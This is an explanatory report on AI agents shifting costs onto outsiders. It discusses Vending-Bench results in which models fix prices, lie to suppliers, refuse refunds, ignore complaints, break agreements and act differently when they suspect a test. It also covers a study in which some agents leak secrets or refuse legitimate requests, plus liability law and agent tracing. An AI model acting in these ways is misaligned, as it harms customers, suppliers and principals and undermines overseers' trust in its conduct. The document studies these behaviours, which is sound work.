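Price-fixing raises the business's revenue instead of lowering its costs. Buyers who pay the higher price lose what the sellers gain, and those who decide not to buy go without a drink, which benefits nobody.

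A false quote is a lie to a supplier about what a competitor charges, meant to get a lower price. The lower price transfers money from the supplier to the buyer, as honest haggling does, so the wrong is the deception. Cartels and false quotes show how a model treats outsiders when its only goal is money, but refunds are better evidence about cost-shifting.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average balance of $8,017.59 over five runs. The previous best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had averaged $5,478.16. Inc. reported a lead of nearly 38%, but the lead calculated from these figures is 46%.

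Andon Labs' list of Opus 4.6's misconduct, quoted in Inc., includes price collusion, lying to suppliers about exclusivity and lying to customers about refunds. In one case the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. It counted the refunds it had avoided as a success. In the arena, the model organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later.

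The most useful comparison for cost-shifting is how Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 handled refunds. Each received hundreds of requests for faulty items, and Opus 4.7 paid none while GPT-5.5 paid all. GPT-5.5 made more money when the two competed in the arena, but averaged $3,413 less than Opus 4.7 when running a machine alone. Refunds probably account for only part of that gap. For example, 300 refunds at $3.50 each would cost $1,050, less than a third of it.

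Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier models' deception. The model still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors. In one run it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after agreeing to a cartel.

This doesn't show that honesty reduces profit, because Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated and often left the machine mostly empty.

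When Opus 4.8 rejected an unethical plan, its reasoning tended to mention possible punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. A model that avoids cartels because it might be reported may join one when reporting seems unlikely.

In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier conduct. Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a nonexistent cheaper competing offer, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, though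 the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than twice as high.

But Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easy an act is to detect, not how much harm it does. If so, customers would have little protection against small losses that are hard to detect, such as an unanswered complaint.

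Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 running a machine alone in July, a record. It beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, though, and its average has a margin of about $2,100 either way. TechFeed reports that in the arena round of 24 July, Opus 5 made about $7,000 and came second to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made about $7,400. The next day, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

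Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 never lied directly to customers but deliberately ignored complaints that called for refunds. Ignoring such complaints shifts costs onto customers without deceiving them, so it would not be detected by testing only for lies.

Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke one. These figures are better evidence of whether rivals could trust the models than of harm to customers. For example, Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle ($1.50 wholesale), then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Sol had given up one cent of its 65-cent margin to take those sales, and its customers paid one cent less than the cartel price. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5.

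### The autumn models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers three more models, each of which ran a vending machine alone six times. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows it invented the false one. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price.

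| Model | Average balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The two models that didn't lie have the highest and the lowest balances in the table, so a model doesn't need to lie to do well.

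Some other conduct in September was closer to cost-shifting. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which left suppliers to bear the cost of the extra stock. It also refused most refunds. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times, but it too refused refunds.

These models don't fit neatly into the four readings. Grok 4.7 came close to counting only its principal's costs. Opus 5.5 obeyed the rule against cartels, which protects outsiders, but ignored other limits that do the same. GPT-5.5's refunds fit the bounded reading, since a business usually owes its customers a refund for faulty goods. They would also fit the all-costs reading, but paying a debt doesn't show that a model gives customers' losses any weight of their own. A better test would be whether a model gave up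 money to spare outsiders a loss it had no duty to prevent.

### An invitation to be ruthless

A model could reasonably take "whatever it takes" as permission to compete aggressively. Bluffing is common in business negotiations, and in a game with one score, a good player tries to maximise it. On this view, the results show that the models follow instructions, and a shop owner who wants kinder behaviour should ask for it.

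This explains some of the bluffing, but not the differences between models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were in the same simulation and didn't lie. Fable 5 didn't treat the instruction as permission for everything, since it refused to commit fraud. In one run it described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it anyway because it could pass as "market stabilization". It wouldn't have needed that cover story if it had taken the instruction to permit cartels.

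The objection is a better argument against applying these results to ordinary instructions. An agent told to "minimise delivery cost" hasn't been told it can do anything it likes, so it might treat the shop's customers better than Opus 5 treated the vending machine's. Even the stronger wording wouldn't be an excuse under OpenAI's guidance, which says that "by any means" doesn't authorise fraud.

### Playing in a simulation

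The models often realise that the business isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If it was right, skipping the payment harmed nobody and may be little evidence of how the model would treat real customers.

Inc. Russia reports that Andon Labs' researchers accept that the models knew about the simulation, and that their evidence is more a set of observations than a firm ranking of trustworthiness. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. An agent that behaves badly only in simulations is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes the real world for one. Claude Mythos 5 made this mistake when it uploaded malware to a real software library that it thought was part of a simulation.

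Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, was more hopeful in Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). He thought released models were less likely to scheme in this way because developers test and train them further before release. Later results count against this. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both lied to suppliers, and Andon Labs lists the price of running them through their developers' paid services, so businesses could already use them.

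Knowing about a test can also make a model behave better. In a different kind of experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes told them it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Telling them this cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, which took a couple of days, as very tentative.

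Both effects can occur in the same model. It has less reason to treat customers well if it thinks they are imaginary, but more reason if it thinks someone is grading its conduct. Vending-Bench states that only money counts, which should encourage the first thought more than the second. The net effect is hard to predict, and developers publish little about it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse.

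By November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable 5.2 had recognised Vending-Bench itself and recalled details from its paper, including that every product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and took customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, haggled weakly and finished 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, since Andon Labs publicly says that suppliers may cheat or fail and that customers may demand refunds. But if a model believes a complaint is an exam question, its refund is poor evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

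### Targets that conflict with other people's safety

The benchmark by Li and colleagues, in which a model altered patients' laboratory values to fill a clinical trial, has two advantages over Vending-Bench. It measures how often models break a constraint, and the people at risk are outsiders who could suffer much greater harm than losing $3.50.

Opus 4.7 had no violations in those tests, yet it left hundreds of vending customers without refunds. It may recognise a falsified medical record as wrong more readily than an ignored complaint, or perhaps the phrase "whatever it takes" made the difference. An owner can't conclude from an agent's lack of violations on one benchmark that it will treat customers fairly in another setting. The harms in the delivery example, such as a long wait or a noisy van, are more like the missing refunds than the falsified medical records.

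To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the instruction and keep everything else the same. They could have one model run the same vending machine under three rules, for example "maximise your balance", "maximise your balance by lawful means" and "maximise your balance without leaving customers worse off", and count the refunds it paid. No published test appears to vary only the wording of a cost rule. Li and colleagues come fairly close, because they wrote one version of each job that orders the agent to produce the result and another that only puts it under pressure from the target. Köbis and colleagues varied the warnings given to models that reported die rolls, and found that a specific ban worked much better than a general appeal to fairness. That suggests the second and third rules might work less well than "refund every customer who receives a faulty item", though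 findings about reporting die rolls may not apply to running a business.

### Agents that give too much away

Agents can also do the opposite and cost their principal money, either for someone else's benefit or for no good reason. After the original simulation, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a small real shop to see how such results carry over to the physical world. Futurism reports that in a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, Claude had $1,000 to run a vending kiosk. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Models have changed since then, so the contrast with Opus 4.6's cartel doesn't show that agents treat real people better than simulated ones.

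*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* studied this kind of failure more systematically. It tested 13 models as agents dealing with someone whose interests differed from their principal's. In one illustration, a woman asks $15,000 for a used car and tells her agent not to reveal that she would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500, take it or leave it. The agent agrees, subject to checking with her, and adds that she is keen to sell. If the sale goes through, she will receive $500 less than her minimum.

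Nine of the models did fairly well overall, leaking private information in 12% of runs on the main set of tasks and 18% on a new set. These rates combine three versions of the prompt, two of which included an explicit instruction to protect the principal, so some leaks happened despite that instruction.

The three worst models rarely leaked, doing so in 3% of runs on the main tasks and 1% on the fresh ones. They failed mainly by refusing legitimate requests, in 67% of runs on the main tasks and 82% on the fresh ones. For example, an agent might decline to summarise its principal's own notes because it treated them as confidential. The remaining model fell between the two groups.

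The study traces the leaks and concessions to training that rewards a model for helping whoever it is talking to. An agent that gives in for this reason isn't weighing everyone's costs, because it favours the person in the conversation over people who aren't there, including its principal. Both of the remedies that the researchers tried, a set of loyalty rules in the prompt and further training, reduced leaks only at the price of more refusals, or the reverse. (One of the two researchers, Bojie Li, works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills.)

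The shop's delivery agent could fail both the customers and the shop on the same day. It might book plan C, leaving 100 customers waiting at home, and then tell the van firm how much more the shop would have paid.

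## Whether law and prices can catch the costs an agent ignores

A vending agent that ignores complaints saves money only as long as nobody makes its principal pay. On the principal-only reading, courts, regulators and prices should do that, under the division of labour that Friedman defended. If the principal had to pay for every harm, an agent that considered only its principal's costs would avoid most of the damage.

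### Four conditions for charging a harm

A principal pays for the full harm only if someone notices it, traces it to the principal and finds it large enough to pursue, and the charge matches the whole loss. Shortfalls at these stages compound. If people notice 80% of harms, trace 80% of those, pursue 80% of the ones they trace and recover 80% of the loss in each case they pursue, principals pay for 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the harm their agents do.

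In the delivery example, suppose charges at this rate replace the litter fine and also cover noise and waiting. Plan D then costs the shop €820 plus 41% of €250, about €922, and plan B costs €900 plus 41% of €60, about €925. Plan D is still slightly cheaper, so the agent chooses it and leaves packaging in the street. If each rate were 85%, principals would pay about 52% of the harm and the agent would switch to plan B.

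Ordinary compensation covers only the loss itself. As with the litter fine, a larger charge could make up for the cases that never reach a court. If the first three rates are each 80%, about half of all harms reach court, so the charge would have to be nearly twice the loss.

### Two euros from each of 10,000 people

Suppose an online shop's agent switches to thinner packaging. This saves 80 cents a parcel, but €2 worth of the contents breaks in each of 10,000 parcels. The shop saves €8,000 and its customers lose €20,000. The customers notice the damage and know who sent the parcel, so the case meets the first two conditions. But a complaint takes twenty minutes, which most people value at more than €2, so no one sues and the shop pays none of the €20,000.

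If the packaging instead broke one customer's €9,000 sculpture, that customer would claim compensation and the shop would lose €1,000 on the change. An agent that counts only the shop's costs therefore prefers the plan that does more than twice as much damage, because that plan spreads the damage thinly across many customers.

A joint claim could change this. If the lawyers took €6,000 and sending each payment cost €1, customers would receive 40 cents each. The shop would still pay €20,000, so its agent would go back to thicker packaging. A regulator's fine of €20,000 would have the same effect on the agent but give the customers nothing. So it is easier to fix the agent's incentives than to compensate the people it harmed.

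Some laws apply only when the loss reaches a minimum amount. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking statute, requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. If the agents of ten unconnected users each cost a website $1,000, the website would lose $10,000 but probably couldn't use this law against any of them.

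### Safeguards that commerce already has

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic, because strangers have traded at a distance for centuries and have built institutions to make it safe. Card companies protect buyers against sellers who don't deliver. Amazon guarantees some purchases up to $2,500 and warns shoppers about products that other customers often return. Ratings help buyers in a large market learn which sellers to trust, as gossip does in a small town.

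Software interfaces add another check. An application programming interface, or API, specifies what one program must send another to get a given response. To place an order, for example, an agent may have to supply a product number, an address, card details and proof of identity. Desai and Riedl argue that an agent can't buy anything without the seller's cooperation, so sellers can refuse agents that misbehave.

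Existing law can also make a company pay for what its software does. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, and a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024. The case met the conditions unusually well, because the customer knew what he had lost and which company had promised it.

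These safeguards mostly protect buyers and sellers. A customer who waits all day under plan C can leave a bad review, but the residents whom plan B wakes bought nothing, so they can't dispute a purchase or leave a rating. Desai and Riedl themselves ask whether many agents, all told to buy hand sanitiser after a disaster, might crash a shop's website, but they expect technical barriers to prevent this. An agent that works through an ordinary web browser gets past some of those barriers because it can look like a person to the shop.

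### Bargaining instead of suing

People can sometimes settle a harm by bargaining. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase described a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. If bargaining costs nothing, the rancher adds a steer only when it earns more than the crops it destroys are worth. The herd is therefore the same size whether the law makes the rancher compensate the farmer or leaves the farmer to pay the rancher to keep fewer cattle.

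The earlier arrangement in which each customer pays €1.10 more for plan B would be a deal of this kind. If the customers instead had a right to a short delivery slot, the shop would have to pay them €300 to give it up. That is more than plan C saves, so the shop would again use plan B.

The theory makes strong assumptions:

- Everyone knows who has the right to do what.
- Everyone affected can take part, and knows what each plan would cost them.
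- Negotiating and enforcing the deal cost nothing.
- Nobody wrecks the deal by holding out for a larger share.
- How rich people are doesn't affect what they would pay or accept. (This is needed only for the outcome to be the same whoever holds the right.)

The last assumption fails if a poor household would refuse €20 to give up a quiet night but couldn't afford to pay €20 for one. Coase thought costless bargaining very unrealistic, and went on to discuss what the law should do when bargaining is costly.

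AI agents could make it more realistic. Moving from plan C to plan B saves everyone €190 in total. If negotiating takes each of the 100 customers €2 worth of time, it costs €200, which is more than the deal saves. If each customer has an agent that can negotiate for 5 cents, the total is €5. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that people keep to them very cheaply. They draw on Coase's earlier work on why firms exist, but the same savings would help people bargain over harm. An agent could also file a €2 claim for a few cents, which would make it worth claiming for the broken goods in the earlier case.

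But cheaper bargaining helps only the people who take part in it. Residents without agents may never hear about the deal, and people not yet born can't join it. Threats also become easier to make, since an agent could announce noisy night vans just to be paid to cancel them. Shahidi and colleagues also warn of congestion, prices that are harder to compare and costs that agents impose on one another. Each person may have good reason to adopt an agent even if everyone ends up worse off, as with the two roads to the station.

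### Fast agents and slow supervision

Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work on software that acts very quickly and for reasons nobody can interpret. Speed does make monitoring difficult. An agent that places an order every second places 86,400 a day, so a reviewer who checks 100 a day sees about one in 860.

Fines may influence AI agents even though software can't fear them. An agent told to minimise costs will respond to any charge it expects its principal to bear, perhaps more reliably than a busy manager would. The opacity of an agent's reasoning matters most when the victim has to prove that someone was careless. A rule that made principals pay for harm whatever the agent's reasons would avoid that difficulty, though someone would still have to notice the harm and trace it.

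Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible, settle who is liable for them, and serve a principle of inclusivity. Desai and Riedl reply that these proposals are too broad to guide engineers in what to build. They add that weighing many people's interests can lead to paralysis unless someone ranks those interests, and that software is in some ways easier to monitor than a person. They are probably right about monitoring purchases, which leave a record at the checkout. Kolt's doubts are more convincing for harms that occur without a purchase, such as noise.

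### Finding out whose agent it was

Tracing can fail even when nobody is hiding. Chocron and colleagues describe a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms an outside company's service. The company can see the flood of requests and where on the network they come from, but not whose agent sent them. The vendor that supplies the agent's language model has logs linked to a customer's account, but it can't see what the agent did outside the vendor's systems. Neither can identify the agent's owner on its own, so the company doesn't know whom to charge.

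In a serious 2026 incident that followed this pattern, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its tests. It became clear that OpenAI's agent was the attacker only when the two investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can solve individual cases like this, but not as fast as agents may produce them.

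They propose planting a marker, called a canary, in something the agent will read. A website might show the agent an unusual reference code, for example. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, then asks the model vendor to search a short period of its logs for that code and find the account. In their tests, this identified agents almost perfectly when the owner wasn't trying to evade it. They also developed markers based on the content the agent needs for its task, for cases where the owner rewrites incoming text to remove codes.

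The method requires a cooperative vendor and an agent that is still reading when somebody plants the marker. It doesn't work for agents whose owners run the model on their own machines. It also takes time, and few people would start a search over €2.

Even when the agents' owners can be found, it may be unclear what each one owes. Suppose a website can handle 25,000 requests a minute and thirty agents each send 1,000. The site crashes, but it would have crashed even with one fewer agent. If a court required proof that the site would have stayed up without a particular agent, no owner would be liable. Splitting the loss thirty ways would be fairer, provided the site could find all thirty owners.

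### The user, the developer and the courts

The most relevant recent court decision concerns Perplexity, whose browser includes an AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site the following March. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether users' agents may enter online platforms. The court let that ruling stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

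The judges held that, under the anti-hacking law, the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity probably hadn't. Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions and never contact Amazon's servers directly. Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or a direct connection.

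The decision determines access to Amazon but not who bears the costs. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for other wrongs, and said Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the users, who might now face claims themselves.

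If later courts apply the same approach to costs, the €2 case could arise in reverse. Suppose 10,000 users' agents each cost a shop €2 in extra work. The shop knows it has lost €20,000, but it would have to pursue 10,000 people for €2 each. Charging the developer would be far cheaper, and the developer could change the agent for everyone, but the developer would also be paying for instructions that users chose. A sensible rule might charge developers for harms that come from how an agent works, such as flooding a site with requests, and users for harms they asked for.

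Companies can also assign responsibility by contract. Wells Fargo's terms now make customers who give an AI agent their login details solely responsible for anything it does, according to NEPM's *AI agents can save you money*. The terms protect the bank but not third parties harmed by the agent.

### Shoppers with agents

Consumer agents began to spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's email, fill in forms and shop. NEPM reports that, by Meta's count, Muse had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks. On Black Friday, agents' traffic to retailers grew by 47% and human shoppers' by 28%, according to the web security firm DataDome. These growth rates don't show what share of visits agents make. If agents had previously made 2% of these visits, they would now make about 2.3%.

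AI agents seem to make few actual purchases. Rzeczpospolita's *Cztery kursy Ubera i znikomy ruch na Airbnb* reports that agents ordered four Uber rides in the week of Halloween, one of Uber's busiest weeks. Outside agents had placed a few hundred orders with the delivery company DoorDash, which handles nearly a billion a quarter. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, said its volume of agent purchases was small but growing.

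Agents may affect businesses sooner through refunds and phone calls. NEPM reports that Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker, had an agent, Muse, that noticed some shirts he had bought were now on sale. The shop refused to match the price. Muse then suggested how to word a request for a one-time exception, and he got $54.11 back. The refund is a transfer, but the time staff spent on his two requests is a real cost, though probably a small one here.

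The company's loss can be much larger than the user's gain. Suppose an agent asks for a €5 credit that the company doesn't owe, and each request costs the user 10 cents and the company €6 in staff time. If one request in twenty succeeds, twenty requests cost the user €2 and win €5, while the company pays out €5 and spends €120 on staff. The user is €3 better off, so an agent that counted only its user's costs would keep asking, even though the company is €125 worse off and €122 has gone on wasted effort.

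When the company does owe the money, the same persistence is useful because it makes the company pay for its mistakes and gives it a reason to make fewer. Birnbaum (2026), in *Your Customers Just Got an AI Agent*, observes that agents now pursue claims people used to think weren't worth the trouble. He forecasts a risk that thousands of agents could find the same loophole and overwhelm a company's support staff, even if each request were legitimate. He recommends clearer policies and checks on agents' identity rather than simply blocking agents.

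### How firms respond and who pays

Amazon has already blocked Muse. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, the company objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and creates privacy and security risks. Meta says Muse can't see users' passwords or payment details. Shopify, by contrast, is giving Muse its own checkout lane, Birnbaum reports.

Other responses are still predictions. The Business Times column *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* suggests that firms might raise prices, charge agents more than people, or give agents slower deliveries and fewer options. Another column in the paper, *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. If a customer's agent and a company's agent each spend €1 fighting over the same €10 discount, one side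 gets the €10, but together they are €2 worse off.

Customers without agents could end up paying for the discounts that agents obtain. Suppose an internet provider has 100 customers who each pay €20 a month, and agents get the price down to €14 for 30 of them. The provider loses €180 a month. If it recovered that from the other 70, each would pay about €2.57 more, which is a transfer to the customers with agents. If dealing with the agents also took €60 of staff time a month, the increase would be €3.43, and no customer would benefit from the extra 86 cents.

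The provider might not be able to do this. If those 70 customers would accept a higher price, it has probably charged them one already. In that case, its owners would bear the loss instead. The Business Times describes such savings as money clawed back from firms that profit from inattentive customers. But where competition has forced firms to spend those profits on cheap introductory offers, firms that lose the profits could stop making the offers.

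Phone lines may be a harder case, because callers spend time rather than money. In November, Meta let paying subscribers have Muse phone US businesses. Engadget's *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (2026) describes a call in which a Meta employee's agent waited 15 minutes for a car dealership to answer. A person might give up after that long or not call at all, but an agent loses almost nothing by waiting. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, predicts that agents could vastly increase the number of calls, including those to public services.

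Even a few extra calls can matter when a line is nearly full. In a standard model of a queue with one operator, the average wait is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours,

where λ is the number of calls that arrive each hour and μ is the number the operator can answer. If the operator can answer 20 calls an hour and 18 arrive, callers wait 27 minutes on average. If 19 arrive, they wait 57 minutes. One more call an hour therefore costs the other 18 callers nine hours between them, and the agent's user pays for none of it.

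The service could block agents, but Loosemore points out that having an agent call may be a reasonable adjustment for some people, such as those with a disability. It could instead charge agents for the delay they cause and exempt people who need an agent. Either way, it would have to know which callers were agents, and Muse didn't say outright that it was an AI when it called the dealership.
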